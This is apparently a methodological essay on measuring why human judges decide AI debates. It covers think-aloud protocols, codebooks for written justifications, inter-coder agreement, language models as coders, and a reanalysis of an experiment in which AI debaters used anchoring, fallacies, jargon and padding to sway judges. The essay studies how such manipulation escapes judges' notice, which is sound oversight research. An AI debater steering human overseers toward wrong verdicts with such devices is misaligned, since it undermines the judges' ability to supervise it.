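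For 50 of the 72, the best program also belonged to a different family depending on whether the language model had seen the protocol or only the choices. Seeing the protocols shifted the model from programs that weigh two options directly against each other towards programs that first work out a value for each option separately. Tom and Maria's identical votes likewise fit more than one account of how they decided. The figure of 50 is hard to interpret, though, because rerunning the search on the same data might also change which family wins. The better predictions are the stronger result, and a debate researcher would need many verdicts from each judge to run the same test.

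### Whether talking changes the verdict

A protocol is of little use if talking makes people decide differently. Ericsson and Simon reviewed the early experiments on this. In one, Karpf (1973) had people solve problems by finding the feature that distinguished pairs of letters. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later pooled 94 studies that compared people who verbalized their thoughts with people who did the same task in silence. Across nearly 3,500 participants, the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People told to describe or explain their thinking, however, performed better than people who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. Ericsson is defending his own method, but other researchers have found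 much the same.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and another 60 play without being told to think aloud. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group took 125 seconds on average, and the other group took 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud didn't change how people solved them. However, Wurgaft and colleagues cite Russo and colleagues (1989) as finding that verbalizing did change how people did their tasks.

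Nearly all of this concerns accuracy on tasks with right answers, but a debate researcher needs to know whether thinking aloud changes how judges reach a verdict. If Tom heard himself say "we're against it," he might feel embarrassed and read the rest more carefully. The protocols would then describe judges who are less partisan than the silent ones whose verdicts train the model. Researchers can check for this by having some judges read silently and comparing the party effect in the two groups.

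That takes a lot of judges. The comparison needs four groups, talking and silent judges who read that the party supports the cap and talking and silent judges who read that it opposes it. When votes split about evenly, the standard error of the difference between the two party effects is

√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1/√n,

where n is the number of judges in each group. With 100 judges per group it is 10 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way. In the earlier example the whole party effect was 20 points. Thinking aloud could abolish it and a study with 400 judges might well miss the change. Halving the margin would take 1,600.

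### Asking for explanations as well

Plain think-aloud protocols contain few reasons, so some researchers will want judges to explain themselves while they read. Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, show that explaining can change how people perform. Gagné and Smith (1962) asked some players to state a reason for every move, and Ericsson and Simon report that those players found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version of the puzzle. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found that players who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the improvement came from looking for a reason rather than from saying it aloud.

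According to Ericsson and Simon, people who have to explain themselves prefer orderly strategies, which are easier to describe. That preference may be good in a judge, but a developer who wants it would have to ask for explanations in every debate, because explanations from a few judges would be a poor guide to how judges decide when they aren't asked to explain themselves.

Explaining can also make decisions worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was .11 for students who had analyzed their reasons and .55 for those who hadn't, according to *What the Science Actually Says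 About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by Newell and Shanks.

Wilson and Schooler argue that looking for reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to name, such as how chunky a jam is, and that people then base their preference on it. In their second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analyzed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Going through all the attributes made the courses look more alike. If judges are to rate ten factors, it is therefore better to collect the ratings after the verdict, when they can no longer affect it.

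The effect can last beyond the decision. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to keep. Those who had first analyzed their reasons chose different posters than those who hadn't, and were less happy with them three weeks later.

Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows much about the dangers of thinking. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they wrote from memory. Five early participants wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely than the others did, but five people are too few to support a conclusion. Jam is also hard to describe without a taster's vocabulary, and this is less of a problem when people describe arguments.

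The effect of thinking about reasons seems to depend on the task. Mcmackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that it harmed judgment on an "intuitive" task and improved it on an "analytic" one. Checking whether a debater answered a point looks analytic. Deciding whether it is fair to limit what owners may charge is perhaps more intuitive, like rating jam, but there are no expert ratings to compare the answer with. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify a judgment only made people less confident in it.

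The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's views on it has failed to replicate. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported that people took more moderate positions on a policy after explaining in detail how it worked, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. If so, a researcher could make judges less extreme just by asking them for an explanation. The paper's entry in FORRT's online record of replications lists two attempts, by Crawford and Ruscio (2021) and by Walker and colleagues (2023), and both failed. Crawford and Ruscio's participants did say that they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

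### Coding protocols by machine

Think-aloud studies used to be small, often with only a handful of participants, because they took so much labor. Wurgaft and colleagues show that software can now do much of this work. They used a speech-recognition model to transcribe their recordings and a language model to turn each transcript into a map of the arithmetic steps the player had tried. Two of the researchers also mapped 50 recordings by hand, which took each researcher a little over eight hours on average. At that pace, mapping all 4,947 recordings would have taken 816 hours. The language model took less than two hours and cost $74.

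All seven language models the researchers tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, so the gap may be smaller today. A harder problem is checking a model's coding of debate judges' remarks. Because the players were doing arithmetic, the researchers' software could detect when a map contained a wrong sum or used a number the player didn't have, and send it back for correction. No program can check in that way whether "sounds like one of theirs" refers to a party. Debate researchers would have to compare the model's codes with human coders' on a sample large enough to include plenty of the rare remarks they care about most.

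Many recordings are also useless. Of the 6,400 that Wurgaft and colleagues collected, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the game, despite the automatic reminders. They had to drop 99 of the 640 participants entirely.

### Influences that leave no remark

Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that protocols will miss some influences. Recognizing something familiar can take a tenth of a second or less and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. With practice, longer processes also become automatic and stop leaving steps. A judge who has followed politics for thirty years has had a lot of practice reacting to his party's name. He may read "the Civic Party opposes the cap," feel a little warmer towards the speaker, and say only "good point," which would be an honest Level 1 report that omits his reaction to the party.

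So a remark about the party is decent evidence that the judge thought about it, but it doesn't establish that the party decided the vote, as Maria's suspicious rereading of the sales argument showed. If the judge never mentions the party, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

Hurlburt thinks speech is too limited to convey even what people are aware of. His participants sometimes needed half an hour to describe one second of experience, and often reported images and words occurring together. If he is right, a judge talking at normal speed has to leave out most of what they are aware of, and may omit a brief partisan feeling simply because a sentence about landlords was easier to say.

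Judges may also hold things back on purpose. Ericsson and Simon observe that people suppress many of their thoughts in company, including what they think of the others present, and recommend studying thinking in a setting where no listener can react. Leaving the judge alone with a microphone partly achieves this, but the judge still knows that somebody will listen to the recording. Many people who would readily call an argument weak would not want to be heard saying that they stopped reading when they realized whose side the speaker was on.

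Researchers can look in the recordings for signs that judges are withholding thoughts. They could compare how much judges say in the ten seconds after reading the party's position in one version of speech 2 with how much they say after a neutral sentence of the same length in the other. If judges go quiet only after the party's position, some of them may be keeping a thought to themselves. But they may just be thinking harder, and researchers can't tell which from the recording.

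## Turning written reasons into codes

Written justifications are much easier to collect than think-aloud recordings, since a judge can type one in a minute and nobody has to transcribe it. But someone has to sort them all by the same rules before a researcher can say how often judges cited their party. A set of justifications may show a lot of partisanship or hardly any, depending on how the rules tell coders to classify a sentence like "I trust the Civic Party on housing."

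### Units and first drafts

Coders first need to know whether to label each clause, each sentence or the whole justification. For debate verdicts, the whole justification is usually best because most are only a sentence or two long. Splitting them gives coders one more thing to disagree about, and a judge who writes five sentences would count five times.

The coding scheme should allow several codes per justification. Liu and colleagues had their coders record one main reason and, if needed, a secondary one, because many judges gave more than one. If a judge writes two sentences about landlords and adds "and my party agrees," a scheme that allows only a main reason would leave out the mention of the party.

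Some codes come from the research question. A study of party loyalty needs a code for it, even if the first fifty justifications never mention a party. Other codes come from reading a sample. Liu and colleagues drafted theirs after the first dozen responses and added a new one whenever they found a significantly different kind of reasoning. A dozen is enough to find the common reasons but not the rare ones. If 5% of judges mention their party, the chance that none of twelve justifications does so is 0.95¹², or 54%. With 100 justifications, it is below 1%.

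The researcher should then set the drafting sample aside, because rules written to fit particular sentences will work better on those sentences than on new ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, wrote rules for finding certain requests in comments from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated AI responses and commented on them. They then tested the rules on comments they hadn't used in writing the rules.

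Each code also needs a definition and a rule for the cases coders are most likely to disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among human coders and between language models and the humans.

### A codebook for the rent-control debate

With the codebook below, coders mark every code that applies and then choose the main reason.

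| Code | What the judge cites | Example | Ruling on a hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group identity | The judge's own group, or the group a debater or an answer belongs to | "We're against rent caps." | Don't use it if the judge only reports that a debater mentioned a party. |
| Source | Who made or supports a claim | "Economists don't like caps." | Use it for trust in a party. Add group identity if the judge writes "my party" or "our side." |
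| Values | A principle about what is right or fair | "Tenants deserve security." | Don't add group identity just because one party is known for the principle. |
| Evidence | A fact, a figure or a likely consequence | "Landlords will sell." | Use it even if the claim is false. |
| Argument quality | How well a side argued or replied | "The first debater contradicted himself." | Use it for a missing reply, even if the judge names the point that went unanswered. |
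| Debater manner | Tone, confidence, clarity or length | "The second one sounded surer." | "Clear" goes here, but "clear logic" goes under argument quality. |
| Personal circumstances | The judge's own life | "My rent went up twice last year." | Add group identity if the judge speaks for a group. |
| Hunch | A feeling with no stated basis | "Just my gut." | Ignore "I feel that" when a reason follows. |
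| No reason | Nothing, or only the verdict again | "The cap is a bad idea." | Never combine it with another code. |

When a judge cites trust in a party, a coder can't tell from the sentence whether the judge is using the party's record as evidence or just following the party. As a compromise, coders record what the judge wrote, which is that a source deserves trust. If coders also note when the source is a party, the researcher can report a strict count of identity reasons and a broader one that includes trust in parties.

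Some real justifications will still be hard to code under these rulings. In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues ran, a judge choosing between two porters wrote, "I can identify with porter 3's demeanor," and added that this was a bias and that the choice came from the gut. The coders reasonably filed this under gut feeling, since the judge mentioned one, although they also had a code for personal circumstances. But a researcher using the final counts to see how often judges side with people like themselves would miss this answer. Under the codebook above, it would be coded as both hunch and personal circumstances.

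### Four justifications, coded

Here are four invented justifications for verdicts on the rent cap.

| Justification | Codes |
|---|---|
| "The first debater never dealt with owners selling up." | Argument quality |
| "People should be free to charge what they like for what they own." | Values |
| "I trust the Civic Party on housing, and they say no." | Source (a party) |
| "I rent, and renters like us always get squeezed. The first debater also seemed sincere." | Personal circumstances, group identity, debater manner |

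The judge who mentions owners selling up is complaining about a missing reply, and may not even believe that owners would sell, so the remark doesn't count as evidence. The renter's justification gets the identity code even though it mentions no party, because "renters like us" is also a group. A researcher who cares only about parties should have coders note which group the judge means.

Ruth could have written the sentence about charging what you like. Such statements are better coded separately from identity reasons, even though most of her party shares her view. To code them as identity reasons, coders would have to guess the judge's party from the principle and then guess that the party explains the verdict, so the codes would contain the conclusion that the researcher meant to test. Ruth's principle also bears on the merits of the cap, and on a moral question the merits may consist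 mostly of principles like hers.

The other reason to code values and identity separately is that it allows a test. Suppose a random half of the judges read that the Civic Party opposes the cap, and the other half read that the party supports it. If judges who belong to the Civic Party appeal to owners' freedom in 30% of justifications in one version and 10% in the other, the party's position is affecting which principles they cite. If values and identity shared one code, a rise in appeals to owners' freedom would look the same as a rise in mentions of the party.

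### What coders shouldn't know

Coders' opinions of a party can affect how they code its statements. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017), ten coders each read 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. The researchers attached party labels to the statements at random and left some unlabeled. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' label. A populist radical-right party's label also changed their coding, but mainstream parties' labels had no detectable effect. Coders seem to have relied on the labels when a statement was ambiguous.

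Many debate justifications are ambiguous. One example is "I went with the people who understand housing." A coder who knows that the judge belongs to the Civic Party may read "the people" as the party and mark group identity, while a coder who doesn't know will probably mark source. If coders can see the judges' parties, they may find partisanship mainly where they expect it, and their expectations will then make it look as though partisans give more partisan reasons.

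Coders should see only the text of the justifications, in random order, without the judge's party or the version of the debate the judge read. The version is hard to hide, because a judge may reveal it by writing something like "the Civic Party is against it." The researcher can replace party names with "Party A" and stated positions with a neutral marker, then ask coders afterwards to guess the version. If they guess well, the masking has failed, and the researcher should check whether they coded the ambiguous justifications differently in the two versions.

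### Agreement beyond chance

Two people should then code the same justifications without consulting each other. The obvious measure of their success is the percentage of justifications on which they agree, but even coders who picked codes at random would agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement on each code is the share of justifications to which one coder gave that code, multiplied by the share to which the other coder gave it. Total chance agreement is the sum of these products for all the codes. If both coders use "hunch" for 10% of justifications, they will both pick it for the same justification 1% of the time by chance.

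Correcting for chance agreement can matter a great deal. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two coders agreed on 80% of responses about the judge's main reason, and on 80% about whether the judge mentioned a bias or a flaw in the reasoning. Kappa can't be calculated from those percentages alone, so we can suppose, for illustration, that both coders used each code exactly as often as it appears in the published final counts.

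For the main reason, the eight codes have final counts of 92, 56, 38, 17, 17, 11, 9 and 2, out of 242. Chance agreement is then

(92/242)² + (56/242)² + ... + (2/242)² = 0.236,

and kappa is (0.80 − 0.236) / (1 − 0.236), or about 0.74.

For mentions of bias, 206 responses contained none, 13 mentioned a bias directly and 21 mentioned a flaw in the reasoning. Chance agreement rises to 0.747 because most responses were coded "none," and kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747), or about 0.21. A coder who wrote "none" every time would have matched the final codes on 86% of these responses.

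The figure of 0.21 isn't an estimate of how well these coders did. They settled their disagreements before the final counts, and if they had originally marked more mentions of bias, chance agreement would have been lower and kappa higher. But the calculation shows that 80% agreement can be respectable for common reasons and little better than chance for rare ones.

Party loyalty will probably be among the rare reasons. Suppose two coders each mark 50 of 1,000 justifications as group identity, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 920 justifications, or 92%, because both marked 10 and both left 910 unmarked. But kappa is only 0.16, and they agreed on only 10 of the 90 justifications that at least one of them marked. Researchers should therefore calculate kappa separately for each code and report how far the two coders' marked cases overlap.

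Measuring agreement between coders also requires enough cases. If 5% of judges mention a group, a random sample of 100 justifications will contain about five mentions, which is too few. It helps to have both coders read extra justifications containing words such as "party," "we" or "our side," provided the researcher gives these less weight when estimating agreement for the whole set.

After measuring agreement, the coders discuss the cases they disagreed on. When they settle one, they should write the ruling into the codebook and apply it to the justifications they have already coded. The coders in the detective-story study resolved every disagreement about main reasons and mentions of bias this way. Researchers should report the agreement from before the discussion, because agreement reached by discussion doesn't show how consistently the coders worked independently.

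Some disagreements between coders have no right answer. Nakamura and colleagues argue that coders often differ because the text or the rule is ambiguous, rather than because somebody made a mistake, and they propose reporting results as a range that reflects the ambiguity. In the example with 1,000 justifications, a simple range would run from the 10 (1%) that both coders marked to the 90 (9%) that at least one did. If a conclusion holds when 1% of judges cite their group but fails when 9% do, the researcher needs a better codebook before drawing it.

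### Mentions that go missing

Sometimes a researcher codes the whole set with a quick method, such as a search for certain phrases, and then checks it against careful human coding of a sample. The check gives two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged justifications that really contain the reason. Recall is the share of justifications containing the reason that the method flags. Multiplying the number flagged by precision gives the number of correct flags, and dividing by recall scales that up to include the missed cases:

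true cases = flagged × precision / recall.

The correction can be large. To find people who wanted shorter answers, Chen and colleagues wrote rules that searched the PRISM comments for phrases such as "too long" and "keep it brief." The rules flagged 22 of the conversations set aside for testing. A coder who had seen neither the rules nor their results then read all 22 comments and a sample of the unflagged ones. Of the 22 flags, 17 were right, a precision of 0.77, but recall was only 0.22 because the rules missed most indirect requests. The estimated number of true cases is therefore 22 × 0.77 / 0.22, or about 77.

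That number is very uncertain. The 95% interval for recall runs from 0.12 to 0.56, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to 141, even before allowing for error in the precision.

Wide intervals are hard to avoid when a reason is rare. Suppose a phrase search flags 20 of 1,000 debate justifications as mentioning group identity, and a coder reads 100 of the other 980 and finds two that the search missed. That suggests the search missed about 20 in total, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7% of the unflagged justifications, or from 2 to 69 missed mentions. The only way to narrow the interval is to read many more unflagged justifications, nearly all of which won't mention group identity.

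The correction estimates how many judges mentioned their group, but it doesn't identify them. It can also distort a comparison if recall differs between groups. Civic Party members might write "my party," which a search would find easily, while their opponents write "people who see things the way I do." The search would then make the Civic Party look more tribal than its rivals. To compare the groups, researchers have to measure recall in each, which takes about twice as much reading.

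And the correction recovers only mentions, so it can't help with judges like Tom, whose justification never refers to his party.

### How political scientists code voters' reasons

Swiss voters decide several national policy questions a year, and interviewers phone a sample of them about a week after each voting day to ask why they voted as they did. This is fairly close to what a debate judge does, which is to give a yes-or-no verdict on a policy and then explain it. Colombo (2016), in *Partisan, not Ignorant*, analyzed 26,621 of these answers from 34 votes between 2008 and 2012. The interviewers asked for the voter's main reasons, followed up with "And what else?" and recorded up to six reasons.

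Colombo wanted to know how competent voters are, so the codes form a scale. An answer scored 0 if it gave no reason, 1 if it gave only a cue such as "I listened to my party" or a gut feeling, and 2 if it contained an argument about the proposal. Voters got another point for backing up an argument with a reason and another for giving a second argument. About 22% of the answers contained no reason, 9% contained only a cue, and 69% contained at least one argument. A second coder who scored 100 of the answers agreed with Colombo on 83% of them, with a kappa of 0.80. (The shortcut of using final counts gives 0.76 here, so it is rough but not wildly off.)

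The share of Swiss voters who cited their party could be higher or lower than 9%. If a voter gave both a cue and an argument, the scheme counted only the argument, so a voter who said "my party recommended it, and it will save money" is among the 69%. The 9% also includes people who mentioned only a gut feeling. The scheme treats "I think this is fair" as an argument about the proposal, so Ruth, Maria and Tom would all have counted as voters with arguments.

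These were sensible choices for measuring competence. Colombo also didn't take an argument as proof of impartiality, and reports elsewhere in the thesis that voters tend to prefer arguments that suit their party. But a debate researcher who borrows the scale should record every reason a judge gives, because mentions of a party can't be recovered from a single score.

In the Swiss survey, voters with less than a secondary education were also more likely to give no reason, as were people voting on complicated proposals. If one party's judges leave more blanks, fewer of them will mention their party, even if they are just as partisan as the other judges. Comparing only the judges who gave reasons doesn't solve this, since those who wrote nothing may have decided differently. Researchers should at least report how many judges in each group left the reason blank.

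### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of written answers by hand is laborious. Colombo thanks two friends in the acknowledgments for help with "this painstaking activity." On simple coding tasks, language models now seem to be about as consistent as careful people.

The best evidence on how well language models code text comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models, 165 online workers and the three researchers coded the texts from identical instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, while the online workers agreed with them substantially less often. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that divided the researchers.

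Coding with nine codes, several of which can apply at once, is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) lists codebook complexity among the strongest influences on how well models code. It also cites Dunivin (2025), who got a kappa of at least 0.60 on eight of nine codes with GPT-4, a now very old model. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded 756 free-text student answers, and all three gave exactly the same set of codes to 59% of them. This standard is strict because models that agree on two codes but differ on a third count as disagreeing.

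How well a model codes reasons also depends on the topic. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three models on Germans' reasons for taking part in surveys and warned that the models' codes could give very different results from human ones. Yet Mellon and colleagues (2024) found that models did well at sorting British answers about the country's most important problem into more than 50 categories. Reasons for opposing a rent cap are probably familiar to a language model, but the distinction between trusting a party and belonging to it is less familiar, and the model has to take it from the codebook.

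A model can also code most texts correctly and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published studies, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. The best models' codes led to a different conclusion from the human codes for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smaller models' codes did so for about half. The rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some models when classifying ideology and issue framing. The models' codes missed real effects more often than they produced false ones.

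These results look worse than those of Nakamura and colleagues, partly because the models were older and partly because the two studies measured different things. Baumann and colleagues treated the human codes as the truth, so whenever a model and a person read an ambiguous sentence differently, the model was marked wrong. Nakamura and colleagues reject that assumption, with some justification. But they tested whether models agree with people about individual texts, and such agreement doesn't guarantee that conclusions drawn from the codes will also agree. Baumann and colleagues found that a model's codes could lead to unreliable conclusions even on tasks where human coders agreed perfectly.

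Whether coding errors distort a conclusion depends on how they are distributed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push the codes in a particular direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result by any amount if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

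Suppose 500 judges read that the Civic Party opposes the cap and 500 read that it supports it, and 50 in each group mention their party. The model correctly codes all 100 mentions as group identity. But many judges in the first group write that government should stay out of housing, and the model miscodes 45 of these statements as group identity too. It has coded 955 of the 1,000 justifications correctly, yet its codes show 19% of judges in the first group citing their party and 10% in the second, when the true figure is 10% in both.

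Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated on language models the experiment with randomly labeled political statements and found that party labels influenced the models' coding too. Researchers should therefore hide the judge's party and the version of the debate from a model, as they would from a human coder. This is easy to forget when pasting in a whole spreadsheet.

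People still need to code some of the justifications. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, researchers who used 100 human-coded texts alone found false effects about 10% of the time, while those who mixed human and model codes without a statistical correction found them 30% to 40% of the time. The corrections tested reduced false effects but made real ones easier to miss. However, 100 texts are too few for a reason as rare as party loyalty.

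Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models code every text and sending people the ones the models code differently, since those are likely to reveal gaps in the codebook. A debate researcher should also send people a random sample from each group of judges, because the models can all make the same mistake, as they might when coding a reason about government staying out of housing.

The researcher should also choose the model and the instructions before looking at any results. Baumann and colleagues could pick among the models and a handful of rewordings of the instructions to produce a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. A researcher who expects judges to be partisan, and keeps adjusting the instructions until the codes look right, could do the same without meaning to.

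## Coded reasons in AI debate experiments

Coded reasons are most informative when researchers know from an experiment what influenced the verdicts, because they can then check whether the judges mention it. Liu and colleagues showed judges different versions of AI debates about detective stories to see what changed the verdicts, then coded the reasons the judges gave. Nobody in these debates belongs to a party, but the study shows how much of a known influence appears in the judges' stated reasons.

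### Four mysteries, 68 debates

The researchers used four short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought that person guilty. The judges saw only the debate, not the story. Each debater spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to make the accusation, and finally to answer the other side.

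For each story there was one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, in which one debater used a rhetorical device. There were four devices:

- anchoring, or organizing later arguments around facts from the opening speeches
- a logical fallacy, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim
- needless jargon
- extra length

The culprit's accuser used the device in half of the manipulated debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. A judge swayed by the device will therefore end up closer to the truth in some debates and further from it in others.

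The researchers first showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. The devices in the study had therefore already worked on a model, so the results don't measure how an average piece of jargon affects a judge.

The researchers also rewrote only the manipulated debater's speeches and left the opponent's as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never pointed out the padding or the fallacy, although the case for debate depends on opponents exposing such flaws. A live opponent might have made these devices less effective.

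The 369 judges, recruited online, each read one debate and chose a side. They earned an extra 50 cents if they chose the side that accused the actual culprit. They answered questions about bias only after giving their verdict, so that they wouldn't be looking for it as they read.

### How far the devices moved verdicts

The first speaker won the votes of 66.9% of judges when using a device and 49.7% when the second speaker used it. Moving the device from one side to the other changed the vote by 17.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report half of this, 8.6 points, as the average shift toward the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The party effect in the rent-control example compares two opposite versions of a debate, so the comparable figure here is 17.2 points.

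Extra length shifted verdicts by 11.1 points, anchoring by 9.2, jargon by 7.2 and fallacies by 7.1. Only 72 to 76 judges saw each device, and none of the four results is statistically significant by itself.

Of the 72 judges who read a plain debate, 70.8% voted for the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a device. At face value, the devices helped only second speakers. With so few judges, this may well be chance, but the 8.6-point figure comes from a statistical model that assumes a device helps a speaker equally whether they go first or second.

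### What judges cited

For the 242 usable explanations, the table shows how often judges who gave each main reason were right and how often they sided with a debater who used a device. The second measure covers only the 196 judges who explained a verdict on a manipulated debate.

| Main reason | Judges | Right | Sided with the manipulated debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, access or timing | 92 | 41% | 50 of 75 (67%) |
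| Physical evidence | 56 | 77% | 31 of 45 (69%) |
| A suspect's behavior | 38 | 29% | 18 of 29 (62%) |
| A contradiction in someone's story | 9 | 100% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Anything else | 47 | 60% | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| All | 242 | 53% | 121 of 196 (62%) |

"Anything else" combines four codes: motive or character, the quality of the arguments, a hunch, and the judge's own circumstances.

Physical evidence stands out because judges who cited it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that debates might work better if something directed judges toward such evidence, though they acknowledge that the association doesn't prove this. Splitting the figures by story makes the suggestion less convincing.

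| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Briefcase and trophy | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

Judges cited physical evidence almost entirely in the quarterback and necklace stories, which most judges got right anyway. This explains part of the overall accuracy gap between judges who cited physical evidence and those who didn't. In the quarterback story, judges who cited it did slightly worse than the rest, so the remaining advantage comes from the necklace story alone.

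In the necklace story, each suspect had a different kind of clue against them. The culprit's pointed heels left marks in the carpet, which the coders counted as physical evidence. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace, and judges who cited the pockets were often making a point about opportunity. A judge who accused either suspect because the accuser sounded more confident could easily cite the clue against that suspect when asked for a reason.

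The code may therefore record little more than which way the judge voted. In that story, only 2 of the 13 judges who cited opportunity were right. Those judges could have reasoned from the pockets to the colonel's guilt, or they could have picked a side first and then looked for its best clue. The same problem would arise in a debate on rent control, where anyone who votes against the cap can mention landlords selling.

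Speaking order is also confounded with story. The debater who accused the culprit spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two. Judges were right 63% of the time when that debater spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, which Liu and colleagues treat as an effect of order. But the order never changed within a story, so judges may have favored the first speaker, or the quarterback and necklace mysteries may have been easier.

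The coders also recorded what task each judge seemed to be doing. Most, 155 of the 242, were trying to work out who did it, and 13 discussed only the quality of the arguments. Another 46 looked for clues that weren't in the story. The coders agreed less often on this question than on the main reason, so the counts are rough. Still, judges who add their own material to a mystery about a school trophy will probably add much more to a debate about housing.

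### Whether any type of reason protected judges

Except when they cited contradictions, judges sided with the manipulated debater at roughly similar rates whatever reason they gave. Liu and colleagues conclude that relying on any particular kind of reason didn't protect judges from the devices. This could be true, but the rates in the table can't establish it.

Judges who are immune to a device should side with the debater using it about 50% of the time, because each side used it equally often. But among judges who share a code, this holds only if they saw the device equally often on each side. Suppose 80% of the judges who cite physical evidence vote for the first speaker, whichever speaker uses the device. If 30 of the 45 read a debate in which the first speaker used it, 24 of them will side with the speaker who used it, as will 3 of the other 15. That makes 27 of 45, or 60%, even though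 the device had no effect.

An imbalance like this could easily arise, because a device can change what judges cite. The researchers lengthened a speech by giving the debater another supporting reason. If that reason involved a physical clue, more of the judges who read the long version would cite physical evidence. The judges who cited it would then have seen the device more often on one side than on the other.

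The nine judges who cited a contradiction show how misleading the rate can be. All nine read the quarterback story, in which the culprit, the quarterback's mother, says that he left his lunch at home, although it was in his locker. All nine accused her. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate. For two of the eight, the mother's accuser used the device, and for the other six, the accuser's opponent did. Because all eight voted the same way, the number who "sided with the manipulated debater" was two only because of which versions they happened to get.

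Liu and colleagues interpret the low rate as a sign that paying attention to inconsistencies makes judges harder to sway. But immune judges should score about 50%, not 25%. The devices may have backfired, for instance because a fallacious speech for the other side made the mother's contradiction easier to notice. Or six of the eight judges may have got that version by luck. We can't tell which from eight judges who all voted the same way.

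Judges who gave reasons may also differ from those who didn't, since writing one was optional. Of the 101 judges of manipulated debates without a coded reason, 53 (52%) sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 62% of those with one. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the reasons come disproportionately from people whom the devices affected, and a researcher who looked only at judges with reasons would overestimate the devices' effect.

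The groups are also too small. Even if the versions were perfectly balanced, the shift among the 45 judges who cited physical evidence would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, while the effect across the whole study was 8.6 points. The data might look much the same whether those judges were not swayed at all or were swayed twice as easily as the average judge.

A better test would classify judges by their reasons before they encounter a device, so that the device couldn't affect the classification. Every judge in this study did a practice debate first. Researchers could ask for a reason then, code it, and later compare how far the devices move judges who tend to cite evidence and judges who tend to cite behavior. Some judges would change their kind of reason from one debate to the next, which would add noise to the comparison but not bias it in favor of either side.

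### A device that judges rarely mentioned

The coders checked 194 explanations of verdicts on manipulated debates for any sign that the judge had noticed a bias. Only 13 alluded to one, another 19 mentioned a flaw in someone's reasoning, and the remaining 162 did neither.

The experiment gives a rough estimate of how many judges the device swayed. Moving the device to the other side changed the vote by 17 points, so at least 17 in 100 judges, or about 33 of the 194, would have voted differently if it had been moved. By definition, these judges all sided with the debater who used the device. But only 8 of the judges who sided with that debater alluded to a bias, and 9 more mentioned a flaw. Even if all 17 of these judges were among the 33, about half of the 33 gave no sign of the device in their explanations.

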